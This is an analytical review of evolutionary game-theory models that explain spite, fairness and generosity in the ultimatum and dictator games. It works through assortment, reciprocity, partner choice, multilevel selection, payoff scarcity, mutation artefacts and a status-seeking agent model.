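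The result is stronger when a few offspring adopt a strategy at random. Populations in which everyone is fair then disappear, because fair accepters gradually outnumber fair refusers, which lets unfair accepters spread. Only spite keeps fair offers common in this case. If one birth in a thousand produces a random strategy, only about 0.1% of offers are fair without assortment, compared with 47% at r = 0.15.

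This kind of fairness lowers payoffs. In the mixture at r = 0.15, players earn about 0.76 from two games, whereas they would earn 1 in a population made up entirely of fair players or entirely of unfair accepters. Forber and Smead distinguish the refusals from punishment because the refusers make unfair offers themselves. The refusals do not enforce a norm, since more than half of the players make unfair offers and there is no general expectation of fairness.

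The weak point is the assortment. A small population produces some assortment automatically because nobody plays against themselves, but the resulting r is only 1/(N − 1), which exceeds 1/9 only when the population is smaller than ten. The condition for harm gives the same limit when k is 0.1 and h is 0.9. More generally, refusing an offer improves a player's relative success when the offer is below 1/N of the sum. This threshold is 20% in a population of five and 1% in a population of a hundred. The status seeker's one-third threshold corresponds to a population of three.

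Larger populations therefore need another source of assortment, and Forber and Smead suggest encounters between members of different groups. Their model keeps r the same however rare a strategy becomes, which is hard to achieve in practice. With one refuser among 1,000 players, the refuser would have to play 111 times as often as each of the others for them to spend a ninth of their games with it. Forber and Smead acknowledge that a fixed r is an idealisation and that real assortment may change with how common each type is. Their account is plausible for very small groups, but for larger ones it depends on an assumed pattern of encounters.

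### Later models of spite in the ultimatum game

Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, studied finite populations and defined spite as concern only with one's own relative standing. They began with unfair accepters and fair refusers, who are evenly matched, and added other strategies one at a time. Adding fair accepters favours unfairness, and adding spiteful refusers restores the balance.

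In Forber and Smead's example, an unfair accepter earns 0.4 more than a fair refuser does when playing a fair accepter, and 0.4 less when playing a spiteful refuser. Altruists who accept anything therefore make unfair offers more profitable, and spiteful players cancel the advantage. Fairness becomes the most common behaviour only when Zhang and Fu also include players who offer more than half and players who refuse offers that are too high. Spite then becomes rarer as the population grows, as the earlier theory predicts, but fairness remains the most common behaviour. These results assume weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect which strategies spread.

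In *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty replaced assortment with prejudice. Players meet at random and are either prejudiced or unprejudiced. Each has a high or low offer (50% or 10% in the main example) and a high or low minimum demand. When prejudiced players meet each other, they raise low offers and reduce high demands by an amount e. They treat unprejudiced players worse. The level of spite jumps when e reaches 0.2, half the difference between the high and low offers. With 100 players and strong selection, about half the population then plays the spiteful strategy of a low offer and a high demand. Spite also increases with population size, contrary to the small-population theory.

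The jump occurs because, at e = 0.2, a spiteful player offers a prejudiced partner 0.3 and demands 0.3, so two such players begin to accept each other's offers. They still refuse low offers from outsiders. Patra and colleagues also tried a version with hostility towards outsiders but no favours for insiders, and found no sharp rise in spite.

These results overstate how much harm the players do. In the large populations with the most spite, nearly everyone is prejudiced, and above the threshold prejudiced players accept all of each other's offers. Most players the model counts as spiteful therefore rarely refuse an offer. They also earn exactly as much as prejudiced players with low offers and low demands, which probably explains why their share settles near one half. The model explains well how a hostile strategy can survive when the players who use it don't harm each other, but it is less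 informative about how often players would sacrifice money to hurt someone.

Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty studied scarcity in *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026). One player owns a renewable resource and repeatedly offers the other either 50% or 5% of the harvest. Accepting an offer uses up some of the resource, and refusing lets it recover. Players can respond to each other's last move and to whether the resource is plentiful or depleted. If the resource grows quickly, fair divisions are common and spite is rare. If it grows slowly, low offers and refusals dominate while it is depleted. Once it recovers, the players may divide the larger harvest fairly until the resource runs down again.

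In this model, refusing is often a sensible way to save the resource. If a depleted resource yields less than half as much per round as a plentiful one, two patient players who skip every depleted round and harvest in the next will produce more than two who harvest every time. Hamilton would have called such a refusal selfish, because the player who refuses can recover the loss later. The model shows how refusals and fair offers can support each other, but it is weak evidence that a wish to harm others supports fair offers.

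### Why spite cannot produce gifts in the dictator game

All these routes to fair offers depend on a responder who can refuse. A recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse, so even a spiteful one cannot punish a small gift. Without refusals, Forber and Smead's four strategies reduce to two. A player who makes the unfair division keeps 0.9 and one who makes the fair division keeps 0.5, so unfair dictators always do better. Negative assortment leaves fair dictators even worse off, because they more often meet players who give them little.

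A spiteful dictator can harm the recipient without any sacrifice, simply by keeping everything. Selection can favour withholding a benefit even when withholding it is costly, as *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior*, another paper that Forber and Smead published in 2014, demonstrates. In that model, which *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* re-examines, a helpful player gives others a benefit b at no cost, and a spiteful player pays a to withhold it. Anyone who receives no help gets a baseline payoff of 1. Selection favours spite when

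b > a(N − 1) + 1

When a = 0.1, the benefit has to exceed 1.4 in a population of five and 10.9 in a population of a hundred. The more valuable the help, the more a spiteful player gains by withholding it. Dictators have an even stronger reason to withhold, because they keep the money they don't give.

Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, found that some people who refuse low offers give fairly as dictators, while others are spiteful. Recipients in the dictator game can't refuse an offer, so spite could produce gifts only if they had a substitute for refusal, such as leaving a stingy partner.

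### When harm to one is help to another

Spite can overlap with generosity, because harming one individual often helps others. In the example of the five animals, the bystanders gained more from the attack than the attacker did. *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* (Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter, 2006) shows that this is unavoidable in a population of constant size. If one individual's expected number of surviving offspring falls, the expected number for others must rise. An act that costs the actor and harms one group must therefore benefit someone else, and is altruistic towards them.

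They illustrate this with a population of two grey and two white adults, each with two offspring. Only four offspring can survive in total. A grey adult gives up one of its own offspring either to destroy both offspring of a white adult or to help the other grey adult have five. Harming leaves three grey and two white offspring, while helping leaves six grey and four white. The grey share is 60% in both cases, so selection on the grey type is the same. Either way, the actor can expect fewer surviving offspring than if it had done nothing, and the other grey adult can expect more.

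Some insects harm distant relatives to the benefit of closer ones. Honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers, which allows the colony to raise more of the queen's sons. Foster and colleagues put a worker's relatedness at 0.15 to the nephews it destroys and 0.25 to the brothers that replace them, so the exchange favours its genes. Red fire ant workers that carry a certain gene kill queens that lack it, and queens that carry it may benefit. Foster and colleagues call both behaviours spite, although one could equally describe them as altruism towards the survivors.

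Whether an act counts as selfish or spiteful can also depend on how much individuals move between groups. Lehmann and colleagues modelled local groups whose young harm immigrants. In their model, with five adults in each group and a cost equal to 15% of the harm, harming immigrants is selfish if fewer than about 19% of the young migrate, because it increases the parent's own number of surviving offspring. Between about 19% and 35%, the parent loses but its relatives in the group gain enough to make up for it, so the behaviour is spiteful towards outsiders and altruistic towards the group. Above about 35%, the behaviour does not spread.

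A concern for relative success can therefore favour help as well as harm when the comparison is between families or groups. This does not easily extend to gifts between unrelated players of the dictator game. The dictator loses exactly what the recipient gains, so the population average stays the same. If everyone compares themselves with that average, the gift raises the recipient's relative success, lowers the dictator's by the same amount, and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

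In the status model, a gift affects bystanders differently because agents compare themselves only with their neighbours. A gift lowers the status of any agent linked to the recipient but not to the giver, since one of its neighbours has become richer and none has become poorer. In the loose part of the network, where an agent's partners are seldom linked to each other, each gift therefore harms the recipient's other partners. The giver gains no status from this harm because it is not linked to those partners.

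## The view that giving evolves without any concern for rank

Most evolutionary explanations of giving do not require a desire to be ahead of others. In these models, each individual inherits a rule, such as how much to give or whom to help, and the rule spreads if those who follow it leave more descendants than others do. Selection still depends on relative success, but the individuals do not compare their wealth with anyone else's.

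Giving in the dictator game is hard to explain with such models because a gift moves money without creating any. As in the status model, two people who take turns as dictator end up no richer if both always give half than if both always give nothing. For giving to evolve, a gift must be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver, or it must bring the giver some benefit other than a gift in return.

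### Reciprocity when nobody can be sure of meeting again

*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways helping someone can bring a return. In direct reciprocity, people decide whether to cooperate with someone based on their own experience of that person. In indirect reciprocity, they also consider other people's experiences, so a helper may receive help from strangers.

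Direct reciprocity benefits a player when the relationship is worth more than the gain from cheating. If a helper gives up 1 and the other player gains 3, two people who help each other gain 2 each per round. Someone who takes help and returns none gains 3, but only until the partner stops helping. Indirect reciprocity requires observers to distinguish a person who refuses to help a known cheat from one who is stingy, so they usually need to know something about the person who was refused as well.

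Giving in an anonymous dictator game played once seems to bring no future benefit. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue that nobody in our evolutionary past could be certain of never meeting a stranger again. Treating a lasting relationship as a single encounter forfeits all its future benefits, whereas the opposite mistake wastes only one favour. They conclude that selection should favour people who cooperate even when they think another meeting is unlikely.

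A simulation tests the argument with agents who play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players can give up some of their own payoff to help the other. Each does better by not helping, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if neither does. Every generation has 500 agents, who form pairs at random. Some pairs play once and others play many rounds. Before playing, each agent receives a cue, a number that tends to be higher in pairs that will play many rounds, and uses it to judge which kind of pair it is more likely to be in.

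Agents who cooperate play tit-for-tat, helping in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move, while the others never help. The evolving trait is the probability that an agent cooperates despite believing there will be no second round. This probability starts near zero, and agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs for 10,000 generations.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let b be the benefit of help, c its cost, T the average number of rounds in a continuing pair, and p the chance that the pair will continue. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating pays when

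p > c / [(T − 1)(b − c)]

The table compares this threshold with the results of three simulations in which b = 3, c = 1 and half the pairs continue.

| Chance that a belief in a single round is wrong | Average rounds if the pair continues | Chance above which cooperating pays | Cooperation that evolved among agents with that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 5.6% | 96% |
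| 7% | 10 | 5.6% | 47% |

In all three cases, the chance of continuing is above the threshold, and cooperation is least common where that chance is only just above it. In a second set of simulations, Delton and colleagues made the agents act on their beliefs but let evolution set how much evidence they required. With similar settings, the agents came to cooperate in about 60% of the pairs that played only once and failed to cooperate in only 1% of those that continued. The results also held when agents made occasional mistakes, even when they used an unforgiving strategy that ends cooperation after a single failure to help.

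However, help in the simulated prisoner's dilemma is worth three times what the helper gives up, while a dollar given away in the dictator game is worth only a dollar. As b approaches c, the threshold in the formula rises without limit, so no chance of meeting again would be high enough. Applying the result to the dictator game therefore requires assuming that people evolved to be generous where help was valuable, as when a hunter has more meat than the family can eat, and that they bring the same disposition to the laboratory. This is plausible, but the simulations do not test it.

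Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, show that the model's agents behave just as an unbiased, rational player would, so the model gives no reason to think that people have a special bias towards cooperation. In the table, for example, a player who cares only about payoffs and knows that the chance of meeting again is 16% should cooperate if the threshold is 12.5%. Zimmermann and Efferson also see a tension between this result and experiments in which people become more altruistic after seeing something that suggests others are watching, even though it doesn't affect their payoffs.

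Zimmermann and Efferson's other criticism is that the agents are too rigid, because each must choose at the outset between tit-for-tat and never helping. They credit an earlier objection to the model, Zefferman's (2013) *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, with showing that cooperation in single encounters does not reliably evolve once agents can use other forms of reciprocity. They find that it also fails to evolve reliably if agents can respond to new information about how long a relationship will last.

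This flexibility makes a large difference to a cautious player, who withholds help in the first round but starts helping if there is a second. A tit-for-tat partner retaliates once and then cooperates. Over five rounds, the cautious player earns 3 − 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, compared with 10 for someone who helps from the start and 3 for someone who never helps. Wrongly expecting a single round therefore lowers the player's payoff by 2 instead of 7. If the chance of continuing is 16%, caution brings an expected loss of 0.32 from relationships that continue and an expected gain of 0.84 from encounters that do not, so the cautious player does better than someone who helps from the start.

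Delton and Krasnow (2014) defend the original argument in a reply to Zefferman. They describe a traveller at an airport who loses a job by refusing to share a cab with a stranger, though sharing would have required little sacrifice. The example supports their argument because the traveller gets no chance to make amends. Whether uncertainty alone can sustain generosity towards strangers therefore depends on how often a first refusal ends a relationship for good. When people can easily repair a bad start, it makes sense to wait and see before being generous.

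### Dividers who have to be chosen

Partner choice gives a divider a more immediate reason to share, because someone who keeps too much may have nobody to work with. The agents in the status model also leave partners who share too little, but in evolutionary models of partner choice, selection shapes how much people demand.

Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulated 500 individuals who work in pairs. About half produce 1 unit of resources per unit of time and the rest produce 2. Productivity is random at birth and isn't inherited. When two unattached individuals meet, one is randomly chosen as the divider. The other knows what share the divider would give and either accepts or walks away. If they accept, the two work together on those terms until the partnership ends. Individuals inherit the shares they give and the lowest shares they accept,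 with separate values for each combination of productivities. All of these values start at zero, so at first dividers give nothing and their partners accept it.

If finding another partner is quick, the population evolves to the following divisions.

| Divider produces | Chooser produces | Total | Chooser receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 66% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% |

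The shares match what each individual contributes because of their outside options, meaning what they could expect to get elsewhere. Two highly productive individuals make 4 units between them, and since each is equally likely to be the divider, they average 2 each however they share it. A highly productive chooser who meets a less productive divider can therefore hold out for 2 of the 3 units they make together. The divider can expect 1 unit from working with someone similar, so it has no reason to accept less than 1. The only division that satisfies both gives 2 units to the chooser and 1 to the divider.

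The same reasoning explains how sharing starts among people who give nothing. A chooser who is offered nothing can walk away and may be the divider next time. When choosers lose little by waiting, they do better to refuse such an offer, so dividers who offer nothing find no partners.

The division depends on how long individuals wait to meet a potential partner. At the fastest meeting rate Debove and colleagues tried, a lone individual waits an average of half a unit of time for the next encounter, and partnerships last 100 units. At the slowest rate, the average wait is 5,000 units, ten times an individual's lifespan. When finding a partner takes too long, choosers accept almost any offer, and their shares stay very low for thousands of generations. Less productive dividers then keep most of what their more productive partners help to make.

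Debove and colleagues stress that individuals do not evolve to be as generous as possible. They might if they only had to compete to be chosen, but they also have to avoid giving a partner more than it could get elsewhere. In a further version, productivity varied continuously between 1 and 2, and small neural networks, simple programs that turn inputs into outputs, set the shares. Selection adjusted the networks until each individual again received about what it had contributed, even though no individual could have inherited a separate value for every possible partner.

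Debove and colleagues assume that everyone knows a divider's habits without having to learn them, and that no camps or families limit the choice of partners. Both assumptions make the result easier to obtain, and they acknowledge that real hunter-gatherer groups differ in these respects.

The model could still explain some behaviour in the dictator game. If people have evolved to reward contributions, they would naturally split a windfall equally when neither player has earned it. The same preference would also explain why most of List's dictators moved no money when both players had earned theirs. The large minority who keep an unearned windfall are harder to explain. Debove and colleagues suggest that people interpret the situation differently, and so disagree about what counts as a contribution, but such differences could explain almost any division.

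As with reciprocity, the incentive to share in the model is missing from the experiment, where the recipient's outside option is zero. Partner choice can explain a gift there only if people have acquired a sense of fairness that extends to recipients with no alternative. Debove and colleagues believe that selection has produced such a sense, which would make people prefer fair divisions without calculating what their partners could get elsewhere. They accept that their model can't show whether this sense evolved biologically or culturally.

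### Groups that gain from sharing

Giving can also evolve among agents who know nothing about each other and so can neither return favours nor avoid misers. Smaldino, Schank and Miller (2015), in *Evolution of fairness in the dictator game by multilevel selection*, modelled such agents playing the dictator game, in which recipients cannot refuse an offer. The agents need their winnings to reproduce, yet generosity still evolves when they gather in groups and their offspring stay close by.

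The explanation lies in the spread of resources within a group. Suppose two players are equally likely to be the dictator, who divides one unit and gives away a share x. Each gets 1 − x half the time and x the other half. Their average is ½ whatever the share, but the variance, which measures how far results stray from the average, is

(½ − x)²

If a group member is equally likely to be dictator or recipient and the sum to be divided is 1, the variance of that member's income is 0.25 when dictators keep everything, about 0.05 when they give the 28% that human dictators give on average, and zero when they give half. Generosity leaves the group's total income unchanged but makes each member's income steadier.

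A steadier income helps if individuals cannot turn a surplus into offspring as fast as they acquire it. Suppose raising one offspring takes 10 units of food, nobody can raise more than one per season, and food does not keep. Two neighbours with 14 and 6 units raise one offspring between them, or two if they share the food equally. A gift can therefore be worth more to the recipient, who needs the food to raise an offspring, than to the giver, who has more than they can use.

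The example also shows why sharing sometimes does harm. If the two neighbours have only 12 units between them, an equal split leaves each with 6, too few to reproduce, while a split of 10 and 2 produces one offspring. Smaldino and colleagues found that fairness evolves only if resources are not too scarce relative to the agents' lifespan.

Within a group, a miser does better than a generous member. When someone who gives nothing plays with someone who gives half, and each is the dictator half the time, the miser averages 0.75 of the stake per game and the generous player 0.25. Generosity can spread only if groups with many generous members grow fast enough to make up for this loss. Biologists call this combination of selection within and between groups multilevel selection. For generosity to spread this way, generous individuals must live mostly among others like themselves. This happens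 when offspring settle near their parents, because neighbours are then usually relatives.

Low population density helps for the same reason. Sparse populations form separate clusters, so misers who exploit one cluster cannot easily reach the next. Smaldino and colleagues found that fairness evolved most readily at low densities. When agents swap places at random, which destroys the clusters, the average gift stays just above zero.

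A later version of the model covers games with several dictators or several recipients and makes the limit on reproduction explicit. Agents must wait a minimum time between births, and an agent whose resources fall below 90% of what it should have accumulated by then must wait longer. Misers are at particular risk of falling short early in each interval, when their totals vary more relative to the average. Among other misers, the standard deviation of a miser's total is 32% of the average after ten two-player games and about 6% after 270.

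If there are k dictators among n players, an equal distribution requires each dictator to give away 1 − k/n of their money. This is a half in the ordinary game, two-thirds with one dictator and two recipients, and one-third with two dictators and one recipient. The gifts that evolve change in the same direction but are smaller, averaging about 20% with two dictators and one recipient. Human dictators likewise give less when there are other dictators, and give more in total when there are more recipients.

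This agreement is better evidence than a match with a single average, because the same mechanism has to produce several different gifts. But generosity evolves only under restrictive conditions. It doesn't evolve without groups, or when groups can grow to 80 members and more than about 3% of offspring move elsewhere. The advantage of sharing almost disappears when the wait between births is long and shortages do not lengthen it.

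*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) applies similar assumptions to the ultimatum game, in which recipients can refuse an offer. Its main simulations have up to 10,000 agents, who live in groups that split after reaching a maximum size of between 20 and 100. Each agent inherits the offer it makes and the minimum offer it will accept. It plays once per time step and can reproduce only after it has collected enough resources and a minimum interval has passed. The table shows typical results for populations that start with random strategies.

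| | Average offer | Gap between average offer and average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, with or without birth intervals | about 0.2 | about 0.09 |
| Groups, no birth intervals | about 0.3 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Groups and birth intervals | about 0.4 or more | 0.16–0.20 |
| People in experiments | 0.415 | 0.144 |

In the model, proposers offer 41% even though they could apparently exploit responders' willingness to accept 27%, and the extra acts as insurance against refusals, which destroy resources that the group could have used. Suppose one member of a group of ten refuses every offer. Each of the others meets that member in one game out of nine and proposes in half of those games, so it loses the income from one game in 18. Agents need their full expected income to reproduce on time, so these losses delay births throughout the group. Stinginess is also less profitable because agents must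 wait between births even if they become rich early.

Offers stay high even when half of all offspring try to leave their parents' group, and sexual and asexual reproduction give the same results. Offers depend much more on the food supply. If agents need 8–10% more resources than they can expect to collect in a long birth interval, offers fall to about the level found without birth intervals. A surplus of a few per cent can lower offers in larger groups almost to the level found without groups, but in the smallest groups it sometimes raises them as high as 0.87.

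Schank and Miller reply that birth intervals would themselves evolve to match the available resources, so a long-lasting mismatch is unlikely. This is reasonable, but the result then depends on a balance that their model assumes. It also depends on the starting point, since some populations with large groups remain at offers of 0.2 or 0.3 when everyone begins by offering nothing and accepting anything.

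Only part of this explanation applies to the dictator game. Recipients cannot refuse, so a small gift wastes nothing and the group gains no insurance from a larger one. The advantage of a steadier income remains, and this is the effect Smaldino and colleagues relied on.

### When payoffs are rarer than deaths

Smaldino and colleagues explain why a group might benefit from generosity. *Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism* (Evans, 2018) describes conditions in which selection barely acts on how much an individual gives. Its agents live on a square grid and play the ultimatum game with their neighbours. Each has a fixed offer and a fixed minimum acceptable offer, and keeps whatever it wins.

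From time to time, an agent reproduces and its offspring replaces one of its four neighbours. Half the time the poorest neighbour dies, with ties broken at random; otherwise a random neighbour dies. Offspring start with no wealth and inherit their parent's strategy with small random changes. Wealth therefore matters in this model only because it helps an agent outlast others, and the agents have no feelings about it.

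The model is unusual in how seldom agents play. In one set of simulations, the death rate is 80 times the rate at which an agent gets to make an offer. Most agents die without playing, so nearly all of them have no wealth. An agent who has won even a little is almost certainly the richest in its neighbourhood, and winning more would not make it any safer.

Evans proves a general result about such conditions. Suppose z agents compete and one of them dies. Let ε be the probability that an agent with a particular strategy has any wealth, and ε′ the probability that one of its competitors does. Let λ be the probability that an agent survives if it is the only one with wealth. If ε and ε′ are small, the agent's chance of survival is approximately

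1 − 1/z + (ε − ε′)(λ − 1 + 1/z)

The amount of wealth doesn't appear in this expression. A strategy does better by raising the chance of getting something, whatever its average payoff.

In Evans's simulations, z is 4. If just one agent has wealth, it can die only when the victim is chosen at random, so λ is 7/8, and its chance of survival is 3/4 + (ε − ε′)/8. A strategy that wins 0.9 in 1% of lifetimes earns about eight times as much on average as one that wins 0.1 in 1.1% of lifetimes, but selection favours the second.

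Besides rare payoffs, the theorem requires survival to depend on an agent's wealth relative to its competitors', not on a fixed amount. Agents must also compete for survival with different individuals from those they play against. The grid satisfies this because the neighbours of a reproducing agent are not next to each other.

In the ultimatum game, agents avoid ending up with nothing by making offers that others accept. Agents on the grid mostly play relatives with similar strategies, so those who offer less than they would accept themselves are repeatedly refused and soon die out. The survivors all offer at least as much as their own minimum. Selection favors almost none of their strategies over the others, so random changes spread them over all the remaining combinations of offer and minimum.

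Avoiding refusals is enough to produce generous average offers. If an offer and a minimum can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the offer has to be larger, the average offer is 2/3. If agents instead meet many different strategies, a population can avoid refusals by keeping all offers above ½ and all minimums below it. When strategies fill that range evenly, the average offer is 3/4. One in five responders would then refuse an agent who offered 0.4, so that agent would more often end up with nothing than the others would.

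With the death rate at 80, the average offer settles at 0.70 and the average minimum at 0.24. Evans obtained consistent results when he started with half the grid completely selfish and the other half giving everything away. But at lower death rates, selfish strategies can dominate.

The dictator game removes the only reason to make a generous offer in this model. If the dictator gives away any share strictly between 0 and 1, both players end up with something. Because ε is the same for all these shares, the theorem implies that they do about equally well. A gift of 1% keeps the recipient from having nothing just as well as a gift of half does.

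Selection works against dictators who give everything away, because they leave themselves with nothing. Those who give nothing leave the recipient with nothing, which counts against their strategy only if recipients are likely to share it, as relatives on a grid would. Between these extremes, the size of the gift matters only when two agents who both have wealth compete, which is rare. In a well-mixed population, such competition slightly favours the dictator who has kept more. The theorem can explain why selection might tolerate generosity in the dictator game, but not, by itself, why selection would favour it.

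### How random mutation can look like generosity

If selection hardly distinguishes between gifts of 1% and 99%, mutation usually determines the average gift in a simulation. When mutations spread gifts evenly between 0% and 100%, the average drifts towards 50%, and a researcher might easily mistake this for evolved fairness.

*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) identifies this problem in a well-known model from *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues). In that model, each of 100 individuals plays the ultimatum game with all the others in both roles, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. A mutant receives a new offer and a new minimum acceptable offer, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Mutants therefore offer half on average, whatever their parents offered, so mutation keeps raising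 offers while selection lowers them towards zero.

Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these mutations with small changes of up to 0.1 in either direction. The two kinds of mutation differ most at the bottom of the range, where an individual whose parent offers nothing offers 0.5 on average after an original mutation but only 0.025 after a small one. Average offers and minimums fell substantially, which shows that the original results depended heavily on how Rand and colleagues had modelled mutation.

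Part of the problem remains even when mutations are small. If payoffs have almost no influence on who reproduces, strategies drift across the whole range, and their long-run average is again ½. A researcher can therefore obtain any average between 0 and ½ by choosing how strongly payoffs affect reproduction, so a match with the human average is very weak evidence about whether selection favours fairness.

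Akdeniz and van Veelen recommend looking at more than the average. When selection is weak and mutations are rare, members of a simulated population behave almost identically at any one time, but their offers shift between very low and very high over time. In contrast, people differ a lot within populations and much less between them. The simulated offers are also almost unrelated to the minimums responders demand, whereas in experiments across societies, offers are related to what responders will accept.

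The criticism affects the other models to different degrees. In the simulations by Delton and colleagues, cooperation starts near zero and reaches 87% or 96%, well past the midpoint, so random mutation can't be the main cause. Their result of 47% is less convincing on its own because it is so close to the midpoint. Debove and colleagues used small mutations, and their populations settled at 33%, 50% or 66% depending on who contributed more, a pattern that a general drift to the midpoint would not produce.

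Mutation does not seem to be what keeps offers high in Schank and Miller's populations with groups. Their populations without groups have the same mutation rate but reach offers of only 0.1 to 0.2. When they cut the rate to a tenth of its original value in populations with groups, offers did not fall, as they should have if mutation had been holding them up, and for shorter birth intervals they rose slightly. Raising the rate tenfold lowered offers in the larger groups and made the distribution of offers less like the human one.

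When Evans's theorem is applied to the dictator game, the result depends on which gifts mutations can produce. If they could produce only gifts between 0 and 0.2, the average gift would settle near 0.1 instead of 0.5, even though the payoffs from each gift would be unchanged.

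## What produces the giving in the status model: the preference, the freedom to leave or the learning rule

Agents in the status model want to be richer than their neighbours, drop partners whose tally falls below zero, and adjust their shares by trial and error. Snellman and colleagues attribute the giving to the desire to be richer, but any of these three features could be responsible. The status model has no mutation, but a similar doubt arises in evolutionary simulations, where the average gift can depend on how the modeller lets strategies mutate.

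Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, distinguish a model's core assumptions, which matter to its purpose, from accessory assumptions, which the modeller adds to make the program run. They call an important result an artefact if it comes from an accessory assumption that the modeller mistakenly believes makes no difference. The program still does what the modeller intended. Their example is a model whose main finding appears on a grid of squares but disappears on a grid of hexagons.

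Many of the causes in the status model can be traced by hand because its equations are simple. The calculations below are not in the paper by Snellman and colleagues but follow from its equations with M = 1. They assume that agents have enough savings to pay their living costs and that a share that reaches 0 or 1 stays there, which the paper does not specify.

### With fixed partners, a status seeker should give nothing

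Suppose an agent has k partners whom it can neither lose nor replace. By the earlier calculation, each unit it gives to one of them lowers its status by k + 2. It gives the same share to all k partners, so raising that share by d changes its status by

−k(k + 2)d

With ten partners, an agent that raises x from 0 to 0.25 loses 30 units of status in every round. This loss does not depend on the partners' own shares, so the agent does best to give nothing whatever they do.

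An agent that cared only about money would lose just kd, or 2.5 units in the same example. The giver's own wish to be ahead therefore works entirely against giving, and such a wish can produce gifts only through somebody else.

### How the tally sets a minimum gift

When partners can leave, a stingy agent risks its income. Take an isolated pair, i and j, who have no other partners. In i's tally, j's gift counts twice and j's gain counts against it, so the entry for one round is

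2x_j − (1 − x_j + x_i − c) = 3x_j − x_i − 1 + c

If both give the same share and nobody forgets anything, the pair can last only if

x ≥ (1 − c)/2

The minimum is half of the sum when there are no living costs, a quarter when c is 0.5, and nothing when c is 1. A pair that used to be more generous can go below the minimum for a while, because its members have positive tallies to use up. But the deficits accumulate and eventually end the relationship for good.

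The members of the pair may also give different shares. With no living costs, j has to give at least (1 + x_i)/3 to keep its partner, which is two-thirds if i gives everything. If i understood the rule, it could then cut its own share to 5/9, after which j could cut its share to 14/27, or about 52%. They can keep taking turns cutting their shares, but neither can go below one half.

Two agents who each want only to be rich and ahead of the other, and who know when their partner will leave, end up dividing the money equally, even though neither cares about fairness. This result is the best case for the better-than hypothesis.

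In a closed group, where everyone is linked to everyone else, any two members share k − 1 neighbours. A gift therefore still counts only twice in the recipient's tally, because the giver has given the same amount to all the recipient's rivals. Each member gains k − c per round. With forgetting, an entry of −γ0 fades to zero before it can end the tie, so the minimum is

x ≥ (k − c − γ0)/2

The next table applies this to the setting Snellman and colleagues chose as closest to human behaviour, with a living cost of 7.5 and a forgetting rate of 2.

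| Members of the group | Partners each | Gain per round | Smallest share that keeps the group together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 11 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 12 | 4.5 | No share is large enough |

The minimum for a group of eleven equals the average share in the simulation. This is probably a coincidence, since adding or removing one member changes the minimum to 0.75 or to nothing.

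The group of eleven does show how strong the incentive can be. Suppose everyone gives 25% and one member cuts its share to 20%. It gains 6 units of status in that round. The entry against it is −2.6, which forgetting raises only to −0.6, so all ten partners drop it. They take it back a round later, after it has paid its living cost without any income. Its wealth is then 10 units lower, and each partner's 1 unit lower, than if they had kept it for that round. Its status relative to those ten agents is therefore 11 × 10 − 10 × 1 = 100 units lower.

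If all eleven members start giving only 24% at the same time, every entry is −2.02 and the whole group dissolves. One round later, the tallies have faded to zero and the group re-forms. It dissolves again if its members still give too little. This may be why some of the cartels in the simulation repeatedly disband and re-form.

Agents in the loose part of the network face a different minimum because their partners have few neighbours in common. If j has k_j partners, who give it an average share r, and shares no neighbours with i, then j must give at least

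[k_j(1 + r) − c − γ0] / (k_i + k_j + 1)

An agent with many partners therefore usually has to be more generous than one with few. In the earlier example, patrons each had 16 partners and gave 50%, while clients each had six and gave 15%. By this formula, clients could give nothing and patrons only 28% without anyone having a reason to leave. With 27 patrons and 72 clients, the average share given would be about 8%, compared with 24.5% in the original example. The partner numbers are illustrative, but the comparison suggests that the threat of losing partners may explain only part of the giving.

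### It is the recipient's wish to be ahead that matters

An agent that cared only about its own wealth would keep a simpler tally. Its entry for j would be x_j, the gift it received from j, because j's gains and j's gifts to other agents would not matter to it. Since a gift cannot be negative, this agent would never drop anyone, even a partner who gave it nothing. A population of such agents could all give nothing and stay linked forever.

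Strictly, this depends on whether agents cut ties when a tally is exactly zero. In the original paper, they do so only when a tally is negative, but the condition printed in the follow-up paper is zero or below. Under the second version, the money-only agents would have to give each other something, but the smallest possible gift would be enough.

A mixed pair shows the recipient's role most clearly. Suppose i wants to be ahead, j cares only about money, and there are no living costs. Since j will never leave, i can keep everything. But i will leave unless j gives at least a third, so j gives a third. Only the agent that doesn't care about being ahead gives, and it makes 2/3 per round while the status seeker makes 4/3.

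The minimum also rises with the strength of the recipient's preference. If the comparison with others has weight w, the entry in an isolated pair becomes (1 + w)x_j minus w times j's gain, and equal partners must give

x ≥ w(1 − c)/(1 + w)

With no living costs, the gift is a third of the sum at w = 1/2, a half at w = 1 and two-thirds at w = 2. More competitive recipients extract larger gifts. The formula would give exactly 25% at w = 1/3, but, as in the ultimatum game, that match is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

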